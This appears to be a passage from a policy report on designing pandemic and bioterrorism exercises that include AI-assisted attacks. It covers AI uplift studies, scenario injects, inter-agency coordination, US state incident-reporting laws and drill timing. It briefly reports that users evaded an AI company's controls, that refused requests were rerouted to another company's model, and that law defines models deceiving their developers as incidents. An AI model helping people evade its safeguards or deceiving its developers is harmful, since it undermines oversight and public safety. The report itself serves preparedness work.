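All 32 participants returned a questionnaire afterwards, and 69% agreed that the scenarios and model were realistic and plausible, though players can find an inaccurate model convincing. Araz and colleagues believe that a traditional tabletop would have missed many of the gaps they found in the university's plan. They may be right, but they held no traditional tabletop for comparison.

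Other groups have built similar games. UVA Today's *Teaching Pandemic Response Through Gamesmanship* describes a University of Virginia game in which about 20 players run four countries and decide on distancing, travel restrictions and medical care. In 2023 the epidemiologist Lauren Ancel Meyers demonstrated a game for the city of Austin at a Santa Fe Institute workshop. City managers would use it to practise decisions such as when to open an emergency operations centre and how much authority to give it.

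All such models are weakest in their assumptions about how people will respond to a measure. Oxford Martin School's *Smartphone "epigames" could transform how we prepare for future pandemics* describes a way to collect evidence on this. Players' phones use Bluetooth to record who has been near whom, and researchers vary the incentives and information they give different groups, such as a message that close contacts are quarantining. They can observe who takes precautions instead of assuming it. People may be more careless with a game's virus than with a real one, but the results would still be better than a designer's guess.

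For a tabletop with ministers, organisers could combine the two approaches with little extra work. They could keep a fixed story, so that the discussion reaches the subjects they planned, and run the model beforehand with several values for each important assumption. At the end they would show participants the toll for cuts in transmission of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and for a vaccine that arrived three months earlier. The Munich model would have suited this. Its participants would have seen that a 60% cut ends the pandemic, and could have argued about what a government would have to do to achieve one.

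## What should a scenario about an AI-assisted attack contain?

The computer model behind the Munich exercise would have produced the same death toll for a natural virus. To teach responders anything about AI, a scenario has to specify what the attackers' AI did, what traces it left, and how each would change the responders' work. Laboratory experiments, AI companies' reports and published biology offer some guidance.

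### What AI could do for an attacker in late 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. The trial, run in the summer of 2025, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

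With only nine finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with AI dividing the success rate by four or multiplying it by 2.6. The group with AI had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

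Written tests had suggested a bigger effect than the laboratory trial found. OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing a feasible plan is much easier than carrying it out, which probably explains most of the gap.

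The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and the main public evidence about newer ones comes from their developers. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Three months earlier, Anthropic had found it much harder to tell whether a more capable model, Mythos 5, could replace such experts than it had been for that model's predecessors. A company assessing its own model has a reason to understate the danger, because a dangerous model needs costly safeguards, and a reason to overstate it, because a powerful model attracts customers.

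Some evidence comes from what users have tried to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the five cases that Kaelber cited, all involving users in places where the company does not offer Claude. In one case, Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. In another, the company judged that its weaker models had given mostly clerical help. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they meant harm. It treats the cases as evidence that researchers linked to governments of concern routinely evade its controls, and says explicitly that it does not see them as evidence of an imminent threat.

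Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a repost of a newsletter by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, retells the story less carefully. It presents the cases as people "trying to use AI to do harm" and says one user built a system to make venom toxins more harmful, whereas Anthropic reports that the project's stated goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines. A scenario writer who relied on the newsletter would imagine more sinister attackers than the evidence supports.

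Scientists have also used AI to design working viruses. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, reports 16 that infect bacteria. The researchers had built nearly 300 designs, according to CAS, so about one in 20 worked. The viruses attack only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to existing ones, according to Scientific American. The developers of one of the AI models had left viruses that infect animals out of its training data, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. The experiment shows that AI can design a complete virus, but it is weak evidence about whether AI can design viruses that infect people.

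Like some of the Munich participants, sceptics argue that AI does not supply materials or practical skill, and that an attacker also has to test whether a design works. Portside adds that viruses tend to be either very deadly or very contagious, and that this trade-off is hard to get around. The study of bacterial viruses supports the sceptics on testing, since even a skilled university team had to build hundreds of designs to find a few that worked.

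For now, the most defensible attackers in a scenario are a small trained group whom AI saved some time. The Munich scenario's group was close to this. Players who know the evidence may dismiss a scenario in which a teenager starts a pandemic from his bedroom, because the sceptical case is strong against a lone beginner with a chatbot. That case is weaker against an organised group with trained staff and a laboratory, which already has much of what AI cannot supply. Hong and colleagues tested only beginners, so their trial did not measure how much AI speeds up a trained biologist.

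### Six elements that could change a response

A scenario with realistic attackers may not change what responders have to do. It also needs elements that force someone to make a decision they would not otherwise face, and there are six obvious candidates.

| Element | Decision it forces | What to measure | Support for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent outside existing plans | Which precautions to take before anyone knows how the disease spreads | Time until staff recognise that the plan does not fit, and what they use instead | Strong, mostly from natural outbreaks |
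| Several releases at once | Which place gets scarce staff and supplies first | Time until officials connect the outbreaks; what they keep in reserve | Weak as an effect of AI |
| Evidence held by an AI company | Who asks for it, and under what legal power | Time from first suspicion to a usable answer | Strong |
| AI-designed countermeasures held up by trials and manufacturing | Whether to use a product before trials finish; what to promise the public | Dates that officials announce; whether hospital plans depend on them | Strong |
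| A flood of convincing false reports | Which reports to check, and when to stop checking | Share of genuine reports that staff follow up in time | Moderate |
| Responders' own AI tools giving wrong answers | Whether to act on an answer that nobody has checked | How long the error survives, and how many decisions rest on it | Moderate |

The scenario should involve an agent that existing plans do not cover. Britain's experience is reason enough, because the country rehearsed a large influenza pandemic and then faced a coronavirus. AI strengthens the case a little. Kaelber believes that AI already lets moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses but cannot invent a virus from nothing. The fictional disease should therefore resemble a known one but differ from what the plan assumes in one important way, such as not responding to the usual medicine. If it resembles nothing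 at all, the players cannot use what they know and can only guess.

**Several releases at once.** Organisers might include several outbreaks to test how regions share supplies, but they should not present this as something AI has made likelier. The best argument that it has comes from computer crime. Anthropic describes individual hackers who used AI to attack many victims at once, which a year earlier would have taken many skilled people. But software is easy to copy, while somebody has to grow, store and carry a biological agent. The scenario for the 2001 exercise Dark Winter included attacks on three cities without any help from AI.

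A scenario should include evidence held by an AI company, because these companies can see things that governments cannot. Anthropic says it shared its findings on one of the biological cases with the authorities and other AI companies. It banned the accounts in that case, but the operator was back within days. Closing an account can therefore warn a suspect without stopping him, and the police may prefer to watch it for a while. When Claude refused requests, the operator's platform passed them to another company's model, so investigators who asked only one company would have seen only part of the evidence. In a realistic inject, the company might reply that it holds some records but not the ones investigators need.

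Scenario writers are likely to misrepresent AI companies if they guess how those companies handle legal requests. Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped with the US government's 2010 guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, describes a similar mistake in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). He writes that the experts were good at spotting what people ordered but did much less to understand why, and that he would now invite people who understand logistics and customer relationships. An exercise team could likewise ask someone who answers legal requests at an AI company to write the company's lines.

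**AI-designed countermeasures.** Designing a medicine is now often quick, but people still have to test it for safety and make millions of doses. Biohub's *AI-built 'scientists' get the job done quickly* describes AI agents that took a few days to propose dozens of antibodies and similar proteins against new variants of the Covid-19 virus, two of which looked promising in the laboratory. Kaelber estimates that the share of designed proteins that bind to their chosen target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. A health minister who hears on day four that scientists have "designed a treatment" may announce a cure that patients cannot get for months, and an exercise can show whether anyone would stop her from doing so.

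A scenario should include false reports. Anthropic found that one studio's dating apps had used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The personas sent about 2.4 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day. The purpose was financial fraud, and it is a guess that anyone would use the same method against a health department during an outbreak, but the method exists and appears to be cheap. Worried people would also send mistaken reports in good faith during an outbreak, so staff need a way to sort reports regardless of who wrote them.

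A scenario should include the responders' own AI tools, which may mislead them. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. They were beginners, and a specialist might have noticed the mistakes. But during an epidemic many officials work late at night outside their specialty, and they may be as easy to mislead as students.

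### Running the same outbreak with and without AI

If a team does badly in a scenario with all six elements, nobody can tell whether AI was the problem, because the team might have done just as badly in an ordinary epidemic. Organisers could find out by running the same outbreak with and without the AI elements and comparing the results.

The two versions must have the same cases and deaths on the same days. The first two elements, an unfamiliar agent and several releases, would change the epidemic, so they can't be used to measure what AI adds. Organisers should put them in both versions or in neither. The other four can differ between versions without changing the epidemic.

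If the AI version has more injects than the ordinary version, its players will be slower because they have more to do. Each AI inject therefore needs an ordinary counterpart that takes about as much work, except where the exercise is meant to test the effect of extra volume, as with false reports. The invented schedule below is for a one-morning functional exercise in which a state health department works with the police and controllers play everyone else.

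| Time | Version without AI | Version with AI | What evaluators record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, day 1 | Two hospitals report a severe lung disease that their laboratories cannot identify | The same | When anyone first asks whether the outbreak is deliberate |
| 09:40, day 1 | A laboratory supplier phones about a customer who gave a false name | An AI company phones about a user who gave a false name and asked alarming questions | Time until the police have the person's details; who asked for them, and under what power |
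| 10:20, day 2 | The public hotline receives 40 genuine reports and 40 mistaken ones | The hotline receives the same 80 reports and 400 invented ones, written by AI | Share of the 40 genuine reports that staff follow up within an hour |
| 11:00, day 2 | An analyst's summary puts the first patients in the wrong district | The department's AI tool produces a summary with the same mistake | Whether anyone checks the original reports, and how long the mistake lasts |
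| 11:40, day 9 | A university expects to have a candidate treatment in four months | A university has a candidate treatment that AI designed in four days | What date officials give the public for a treatment |
| 12:20, day 9 | The governor asks whether the outbreak was an attack, and by whom | The same | The answer, the evidence for it and how certain the officials sound |

The 11:00 row gives the clearest comparison because the mistake is the same whether the analyst or the AI tool makes it. If teams catch the analyst's mistake but miss the tool's, they trust the tool too much. If they miss both, the department has a problem with checking summaries that a better AI tool will not fix.

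Four of the rows contain an AI element, so a single overall result would not show which of them caused problems. At 09:40, for instance, the police might get the details quickly from the supplier but wait two hours for the AI company because nobody has a contact there. That would be a specific problem that is easy to fix.

A good way to compare the two versions is to recruit eight similar departments and draw lots so that four play each. With only one team per version, a difference might just mean that one team was better, and a team that played both would remember the outbreak the second time. If all four teams in the AI version took longer to contact the police than every team in the other version, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because drawing lots would put the four slowest teams in the AI version only 1 time in 70. A smaller or less consistent difference would need more teams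 to confirm.

Organisers who want to separate the effects of the four elements could use a different design. Including or omitting each element gives 16 possible versions, but eight carefully chosen versions are enough for each element to appear in half the sessions. Organisers can then compare sessions with and without the false reports, for example, because the other elements appear equally often in both groups. One team for each version gives only a rough picture, but this design costs no more than the simpler plan.

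Players should also write down beforehand which elements they expect to slow them most. Otherwise, if the AI company turns out to be the bottleneck, they can easily say afterwards that everyone knew it would be. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues similarly collected predictions of the laboratory trial's results from 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

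The paired design measures how much disruption the AI elements cause if they occur, but it cannot show how likely they are. The amount of disruption also depends partly on the scenario writer's choices. For example, 4,000 invented reports would do more damage than 400, so organisers should try more than one number, as they should with the pathogen's reproduction number.

### Is the response mostly the same anyway?

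Kaelber argues that defence against AI-assisted attacks rests mainly on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few AI-specific elements added. On this view, most of the effort spent on an AI scenario is wasted. Nurses need masks and patients need beds regardless of who made the virus, and a health department that cannot trace contacts in an ordinary outbreak should fix that first.

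This is right about most of the work, and the paired design would probably confirm it. Hospital care ought to look much the same in both versions. But time and attribution could differ, and mistakes about either would affect the rest of the response.

A natural outbreak often starts with a few infected people, while a deliberate release could infect many in a day. At the early pace of the Munich scenario, where cases doubled every 8.5 days, an outbreak that starts with 1,000 infected people is about 85 days ahead of one that starts with a single person. That is most of the 100 days in which CEPI and its partners hope to produce a vaccine. The lost time comes from the attack being deliberate and would be the same without AI, so it is a good reason to rehearse deliberate outbreaks but not a special reason to include AI.

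AI could also give responders time, if a company notices something before anyone falls ill. Whether they use that time depends on what they have already agreed to do. Panjabi, who led biosecurity at the White House, recalls a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the trigger, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed nothing unusual. He wants similar triggers for AI, such as a DNA company receiving an order for a worrying AI-generated sequence. An exercise could open with that order and measure how long officials take to decide whether it is an emergency.

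AI adds most to the attribution part of a scenario. In a natural epidemic nobody needs to find a culprit, and in earlier exercises the attackers tended to confess or the investigators found their compound. When attackers use AI, some of the evidence may be on a private company's servers, possibly in another country, and more groups are plausible suspects. Officials may also have to decide whether to warn the public about a possible second attack while that evidence is still incomplete.

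### Scenarios go out of date

A scenario that names a particular AI model may be wrong within months. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then wrote in August 2026 about improving those safeguards. A scenario in which attackers asked that model for help would have been implausible at launch and might have needed rewriting again by autumn. The laboratory trial also dated quickly, since its participants used models from the summer of 2025 and the results came out in February 2026.

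As AI gains new abilities, organisers might also reasonably add new elements to a scenario, such as an attack on hospital computers during the outbreak. This would have seemed more far-fetched two years ago. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems when it has the right tools and access.

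To make updating easier, the main scenario should describe what AI did for the attackers in general terms, such as saving them several months of work, without naming a model. The writer should also keep the supporting facts on a separate dated page, with a source for each, and check that page before every run. Regular reviews of the field would help with these checks. The spring edition of NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), which appeared about two months after the winter edition, found steady, incremental progress in AI tools for biology and noted that better AI coding tools were lowering the barriers to computational work.

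If organisers update the scenario partway through a series, they cannot tell whether a later team's different result came from the team or from the new text. They should keep the scenario fixed until every team has played, then update it before the next series.

### Publishing without helping attackers

A scenario should tell responders how sick patients are, how the disease seems to spread, what the tests show and what supplies are short. Responders do not need to know how anyone made the agent, so nobody should write that down, even in a restricted annex. If a player asks, the facilitator can truthfully say that the investigators in the story are still working on it. Writers should cut any technical detail that could be removed without changing anyone's decision.

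An invented disease makes it easier to keep dangerous detail out of a scenario, because experts have no real pathogen to refine. The drawback is that doctors cannot draw on experience of the disease, so the organisers have to supply a believable description of its symptoms. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it described real cases. It withheld the institutions, countries, specific agents and techniques, but named the viruses or groups of viruses involved in several cases, which was enough for readers to judge how serious the cases were.

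The results of an exercise can be more sensitive than its scenario. A report that 400 false messages overwhelmed a particular city's hotline would help someone planning to send them. Organisers could tell the city at once, publish the general finding that hotlines need a way to sort reports, and name the city only after it has fixed the problem. The delay needs a fixed end date, or officials may never publish the rest.

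Too much secrecy also does harm, as councils and care homes found after Exercise Cygnus. For an AI scenario, the objectives, decisions, schedule of injects and measured times are nearly always safe to publish, and another country would need them to run the exercise itself. Before publication, a biosecurity specialist and a police officer who had no part in the planning should read the whole package, the specialist to look for technical hints and the officer to look for weaknesses that a criminal could use right away.

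## How can an exercise test coordination between agencies, companies and governments?

Even a well-written scenario shows little about coordination if all the players sit in one room. In a tabletop exercise, the detective, the doctor and the AI expert hear the same briefing together. Nobody has to find out who holds which fact or persuade that person to share it, which would be much of the work in a real outbreak.

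### Who has to work together

| Organisation | What it may know or have first | Why it might hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and health departments | Who is ill, where they have been, what tests show | Patients' privacy and trust |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Suspects, threats, what informants report | A leak could warn a suspect or expose an informant |
| Emergency management agencies | Which places lack supplies | Little reason, but they can't prepare until others tell them what is happening |
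| Armed forces | Aircraft, doctors, stocks of medicine | They may need these themselves |
| AI developers | What a suspect asked a chatbot | Customers' privacy, legal risk, reputation |
| Gene synthesis firms | Who tried to order which DNA | Customers' confidentiality |
| Other governments | Cases and samples from their own territory | Fear of travel bans; rights over samples |
| WHO and the United Nations (UN) | Reports from many countries | They depend on governments' cooperation |

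Some of these interests conflict. Police want to keep a sample sealed and documented so that it can be used as evidence in court, while a laboratory abroad needs part of it to develop a test. Detectives who have found the place of release may want to say nothing until they make an arrest, while health officials want to tell everyone who was there to seek treatment. The police are also trying to save lives, since an attacker who escapes may attack again.

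### Joint investigations in the United States

American police and health officials used to investigate separately. The FBI and CDC's *Joint Criminal and Epidemiological Investigations Handbook* (2015) sets out a joint procedure that starts with triggers, which are facts that should make one side call the other before anyone is sure that a crime has occurred. For example, a health department should call if a disease appears outside its usual region or if patients don't respond to the usual treatment, and police should call if they seize equipment for growing biological agents. Neither list of triggers includes a warning from an AI company or a DNA supplier, so a department that adopted the lists unchanged would have no agreed response to such a warning.

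*Suspected Intentional Use Of Biologic And Toxic Agents*, a guide for outbreak investigators by Papagiotas and Shannon, recommends that the triggers each have a named contact, a means of reaching them and a time limit, such as 30 or 60 minutes. The call would normally go to the weapons of mass destruction coordinator, a designated agent in each of the 56 field offices of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

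The two sides then pool what they know, in person or by phone, and classify the event as no threat, a possible threat or a likely threat. They investigate a likely threat together. For a possible threat, the FBI and CDC guide allows separate investigations, while Papagiotas and Shannon call for a joint one. Early in an ambiguous outbreak, officials would probably choose "possible", so an exercise could easily reveal that a detective and an epidemiologist are following different rules.

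Police and health investigators interview patients together because separate interviews can produce conflicting statements that damage a prosecution. But a patient may not admit in front of a detective that he bought drugs, even though he may have caught the disease where he bought them. The handbook therefore suggests letting patients talk to health staff in confidence. Papagiotas and Shannon add that police don't usually prioritize petty crimes revealed this way but may prosecute them later, which limits what a nurse can honestly promise.

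Access to the scene causes a similar problem. Often the site of exposure is discovered only through health officials' work, and police may then restrict it to protect evidence, which delays the officials who found it. The guide's solution is to collect samples that meet the needs of both police and health officials.

Health officials also tend to announce early that an outbreak is "not bioterrorism". In the United States the FBI makes that judgment, and health officials have no more authority to make it than the police have to declare that something poses no health risk. An exercise can test whether health officials leave the question to the FBI by having a controller, playing a journalist, phone the health department and ask whether the outbreak is an attack.

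Police and health officials have practice responding to real incidents. Papagiotas and Shannon report that in 2017 the FBI was responding almost daily to incidents involving biological agents or toxins, most of them hoaxes or cases involving toxins. But when a letter full of white powder arrives, officials can start with the envelope, the address and the few frightened people involved, so these incidents are poor preparation for an epidemic with no known starting point.

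The handbook advises agencies to agree on a protocol before an exercise rather than write one during it. Where no protocol exists, as is likely between a health department and an AI company, a tabletop exercise could identify the questions a protocol needs to answer, and a functional exercise could test the answers a few months later.

### Vestia: an engineered plague, 2019

NTI and two partners looked at the same conflicts between international organisations in a tabletop exercise for 18 current and former senior leaders in Munich on 14 February 2019. NTI's *Tabletop Exercise for Senior Global Leaders* (2019) describes a fictional outbreak of pneumonic plague in Vestia, an invented country with a weak government and terrorist groups in its countryside. The disease spreads abroad, resists treatment and kills nearly 80% of patients. After two months, Vestia's prime minister asks the UN to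 investigate. German scientists then find that somebody engineered the strain, and the evidence points to terrorist groups in a neighbouring country.

All the participants in the exercise described in *A Spreading Plague* (Cameron, Katz and colleagues, 2019) agreed that WHO would probably lead the health response but was poorly suited to coordinating the police, military and humanitarian work as well. They disagreed about who should. Some wanted the UN to appoint a permanent facilitator outside WHO, because a person appointed during a crisis starts with no staff and no plan. Others preferred to choose someone once the nature of the event was clear, and warned that a facilitator with operational powers would confuse UN bodies that already had their own roles.

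The organisers recommended a permanent facilitator or unit without operational powers. They say the recommendations are their own, so Vestia is not evidence that senior leaders wanted such a role. Some participants thought that creating it would deter attackers, but a discussion could not test this.

The participants generally agreed that everyone had a "duty to share" whatever would help the health response, but they agreed less when they discussed attribution. Those from security backgrounds wanted to consider a firewall between the criminal investigation and the health response, while those from public health feared that a firewall would slow efforts to stop the disease. Health and humanitarian experts also thought attribution could wait, while security experts thought it vital to preventing a second attack. This is the most useful result from Vestia because it shows that people can endorse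 sharing in principle and still refuse a particular request.

Participants raised two other barriers that a national exercise might miss. Aid workers in a war zone depend on being seen as neutral, so they may not want investigators to use their data. The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on genetic resources, might slow the sharing of genetic data. Cameron and colleagues suggest agreeing on the terms for transferring samples and data beforehand.

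The participants noticed that Vestia's government had been cooperative. Investigators in a real case might have to deal with a government that denied the outbreak or had caused it.

### An outbreak in the middle of a war

Many plans rely on the armed forces for extra aircraft and medical staff. The Contested Logistics Wargame II, held at the National Defense University in Washington on 14 and 15 May 2026, tested what happens when the armed forces need those resources themselves. Sandra Thomas, whose consultancy ran the game, describes it in the newsletter Pandora Report. Participants from the military, industry, government and health sectors played five turns, each building on the last. In the final turn, an enemy attacked airports in several American cities while a biological incident emerged in the United States.

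The players could not deal with the two crises one after the other, because both required the same airports, aircraft and officials. Thomas concludes that it is unclear who has authority over distributing medicines when the transport network is already damaged. She also argues that the national stockpile depends on safe routes within the country, which might not exist in a war with a major power. She recommends that the defence, health and homeland security departments plan for this together.

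Her account gives no times, quantities or decisions by particular teams, so readers can't tell whether the players worked out who was in charge, or how long it took them. The gap in authority is plausible, since the health and defence departments have separate plans and budgets, but the evidence for it is one organiser's summary.

### Who is in charge in the United States

American law and policy divide leadership partly according to the cause of the event. The FBI leads the criminal investigation of terrorism. According to War on the Rocks, HHS, the federal health department, leads the response to a pandemic, the Defense Department handles the threat of biological weapons, and 15 federal agencies have overlapping authority under the 2022 biodefence strategy. This division of leadership works badly at the start of a suspicious outbreak, when nobody knows the cause. Even in Crimson Contagion,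 where the disease was plainly natural, officials disagreed about whether HHS or FEMA was in charge.

The White House is supposed to settle disputes between agencies. It had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of Joe Biden's presidency, but at times under Donald Trump nobody there worked only on that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). The White House pandemic office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and none from mid-2025. In July 2026 the administration put one health official in charge of the office and another on the National Security Council, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three councils handle preparedness together. A former official said the small numbers matter because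 "somebody needs to break the tie" when agencies can't agree.

US intelligence agencies have also been reorganising. Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026) reported in April that their National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center was weeks from closing as part of changes meant to improve coverage of biological threats.

The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* argues that not every reorganisation is a decline, noting that the administration combined pandemic work with the rest of biodefence. It still recommends more staff, a stronger FBI capacity for attribution, and putting the national security adviser in charge of biodefence. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a dedicated biosecurity team at HHS that would coordinate across government, and a national system for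 attribution and regular exercises.

The two proposals could coexist, but one puts the coordinator in HHS, which has the scientists, and the other in the White House, which has the authority. In Crimson Contagion, HHS could neither fund other departments nor assign them tasks, which is a reason to prefer the White House for settling disputes. But the national security adviser may be dealing with a war on the day the first patients arrive, as in Thomas's scenario.

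### What AI companies must report, and to whom

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents". In California, the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings. State officials may share it with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies they consider appropriate, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The firm adds that the report is exempt from the state's public records law, which should make companies more candid. But the listed recipients do not include county health departments, which might see the first patients.

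New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident to an office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That department mainly regulates banks and insurers. Davis Polk notes that the office may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, so the duty could change if the federal government adopts such rules.

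Neither deadline helps much with early warning, because of what counts as an incident. New York's definition includes a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in dangerous ways, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A customer's alarming questions fit none of these if they have so far led to no harm. The company can still call the FBI, but that decision depends largely on its own policy.

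The White House accord that AI companies signed in autumn 2026 is voluntary and, as Panjabi points out, largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Most of the actions he wants governments to tie to warning signs are long-term policies, such as independent testing of models and wider screening of DNA orders. Those policies may be sound, but a duty officer who receives a warning also needs to know whom to call immediately.

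The obligations of gene synthesis firms are even less settled. In 2025 Trump gave officials until August to revise the federal policy on screening buyers, but more than a year later they had not produced the new version, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

European officials have already rehearsed this dependence on companies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials responded to a scenario in which criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. They also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. Officials would start with the same lack of information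 in a biological scenario, though it would differ in many other ways.

### Timing every message

An exercise that measures coordination has to keep the players apart. Each organisation stays at its own desks, uses its usual phones and email, and receives only the facts it would really hold. The scenario should spread the evidence so that no single organisation can recognise the attack alone. In the invented example below, there are four such facts:

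1. A hospital has three patients with a severe lung disease that the usual drugs do not help.
2. The police have a landlord's complaint about laboratory equipment in a rented garage.
3. An AI company has closed the account of a user who asked alarming questions.
4. A gene synthesis firm has refused an order because the customer's address was false.

The organisers add several harmless facts of the same kind, such as a customer who mistyped an address. Without them, players would do best by reporting everything to everybody, which in real life would overwhelm the FBI with calls.

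The organisers can run this exercise at real speed over three weeks, because delays of several days don't fit into a two-day exercise. Most players would treat it as a background task that takes a few minutes a day. For every message, the organisers log the sender, the recipient, which of the four facts it contains, when it was sent and when somebody able to act on it replied. The reply matters more than the sending, as the unacknowledged requests in Crimson Contagion showed.

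| Hours after the first signal | What the log shows | Facts the FBI holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital reports its patients to the state health department | 1 of 4 |
| 26 | The health department phones the FBI | 2 of 4 |
| 28 | Joint assessment: possible threat | 2 of 4 |
| 40 | The AI company emails a state emergency office about the closed account | 2 of 4 |
| 208 | An FBI agent receives the company's warning from the emergency office | 3 of 4 |
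| 212 | Joint assessment: likely threat; the FBI tells health officials about the garage | 3 of 4 |
| Never | The synthesis firm tells anyone about the refused order | 3 of 4 |

The FBI's count begins at one because it already had the police complaint. The health department took more than a day to phone the FBI, far longer than the 60 minutes in the guide. The worst delay came later, when a useful warning stayed for a week in an office that had no instructions to forward it. Based on the log, an inexpensive fix could be to give that office the number of the FBI's local coordinator, then test the fix with another message a month later.

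Players who are old colleagues will phone each other without logging the call. Organisers shouldn't forbid these calls, because such friendships are part of real responses and the FBI and CDC encourage them. At the end, organisers can ask every player when they first heard each fact, and correct the log where the answers differ. The log should also record information sent to the wrong people, such as an informant's name emailed to a hospital, because an organisation can score well on speed by telling everybody everything.

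### What a delay costs in cases

A log of delays in hours means little to a minister, so the organisers can convert the delays into infections using the scenario's doubling time, which was 8.5 days in the early phase of NTI's 2025 Munich exercise. If a delay of d days holds up the measures that slow the disease, the number of people infected by the time those measures begin is 2^(d/8.5) times as large.

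| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Infections multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The longer time limit suggested for calling the police | 1.003 |
| 24 hours | California's deadline when danger is imminent | 1.08 |
| 72 hours | New York's deadline | 1.3 |
| 7 days | The forgotten email in the example | 1.8 |
| 15 days | California's ordinary deadline | 3.4 |

If 1,000 people would have been infected by the time health officials acted, a week's delay raises that number to about 1,800. An hour's delay makes almost no difference to the epidemic, but it may matter a great deal to detectives pursuing a suspect. Health officials and detectives therefore need different time targets.

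The factor applies only to delays that postpone a protective measure. In the example, health officials could not look for people exposed at the garage until hour 212, so the lost week probably led to more infections. A late call to the police that changed nothing for patients would add none. The doubling time is also an assumption. In the same model, it was 24 days after governments had cut transmission by 40%, and at that rate a week's delay multiplies infections by only 1.2. The report should give the delay in hours first, then the number of cases for more than one doubling time.

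### Announced and unannounced drills

Players who know the date of an exercise can reread the plan, check the phone numbers and stay near their desks, so an announced drill tests how well the plan works when everybody is ready. An unannounced drill can also test whether anyone answers the phone at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. After the staff changes in Washington, it could show whether the people on the contact list still work at their agencies.

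Comparing announced and unannounced drills takes few resources. Suppose 40 health departments agree to take part. The organisers tell 20 of them, chosen at random, the day and hour of the drill, and tell the others only that it will happen within six months. Every department then receives the same call reporting a suspicious laboratory result, and the organisers time how long each takes to reach the FBI's coordinator. If the announced group takes half an hour and the other group takes four hours, the plan works but the arrangements for nights and weekends do not. If both take four hours, the plan is probably at fault.

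Exercises are hard to keep secret from participants, as when Colorado's health department found out about TOPOFF in advance in 2000. After an exercise, the organisers should ask participants what they had heard in advance, and analyse the departments that knew about it separately from those that didn't.

An unannounced drill can do harm if somebody mistakes it for an attack and sends armed police to a hospital or warns the public. Every message should therefore begin with the word "exercise", one senior person in each organisation should know the date, and anyone should be able to stop the drill with an agreed phrase if a real emergency occurs. Because participants will then know that the call is a drill, it can test whether they can find the right person but not whether they would believe a real call.

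### Cost, secrecy and embarrassment

Small agencies lack the staff time for a full programme of this kind. Two White House officials following several real outbreaks can't spend three weeks on a simulated one. But most of the useful measurements come from the parts that take little time. If each call and its follow-up took half an hour, the drill with 40 departments would occupy one controller for about three working days. The three-week exercise takes more staff time, mainly because somebody has to write the facts and clean the log, so it makes sense to hold it only after the calls have shown that the phone numbers work.

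Secrecy is a harder objection, because intelligence agencies won't put real sources into a shared log and a company won't reveal how it detects misuse. But the log needs only the time, the two parties and the number of the invented fact. A published table showing that a named state takes nine days to reach the FBI would still help an attacker, so organisers should withhold the state's name until it has fixed the problem. The parts of a response that run on classified networks need a separate exercise on those networks, and the public will probably never see its results.

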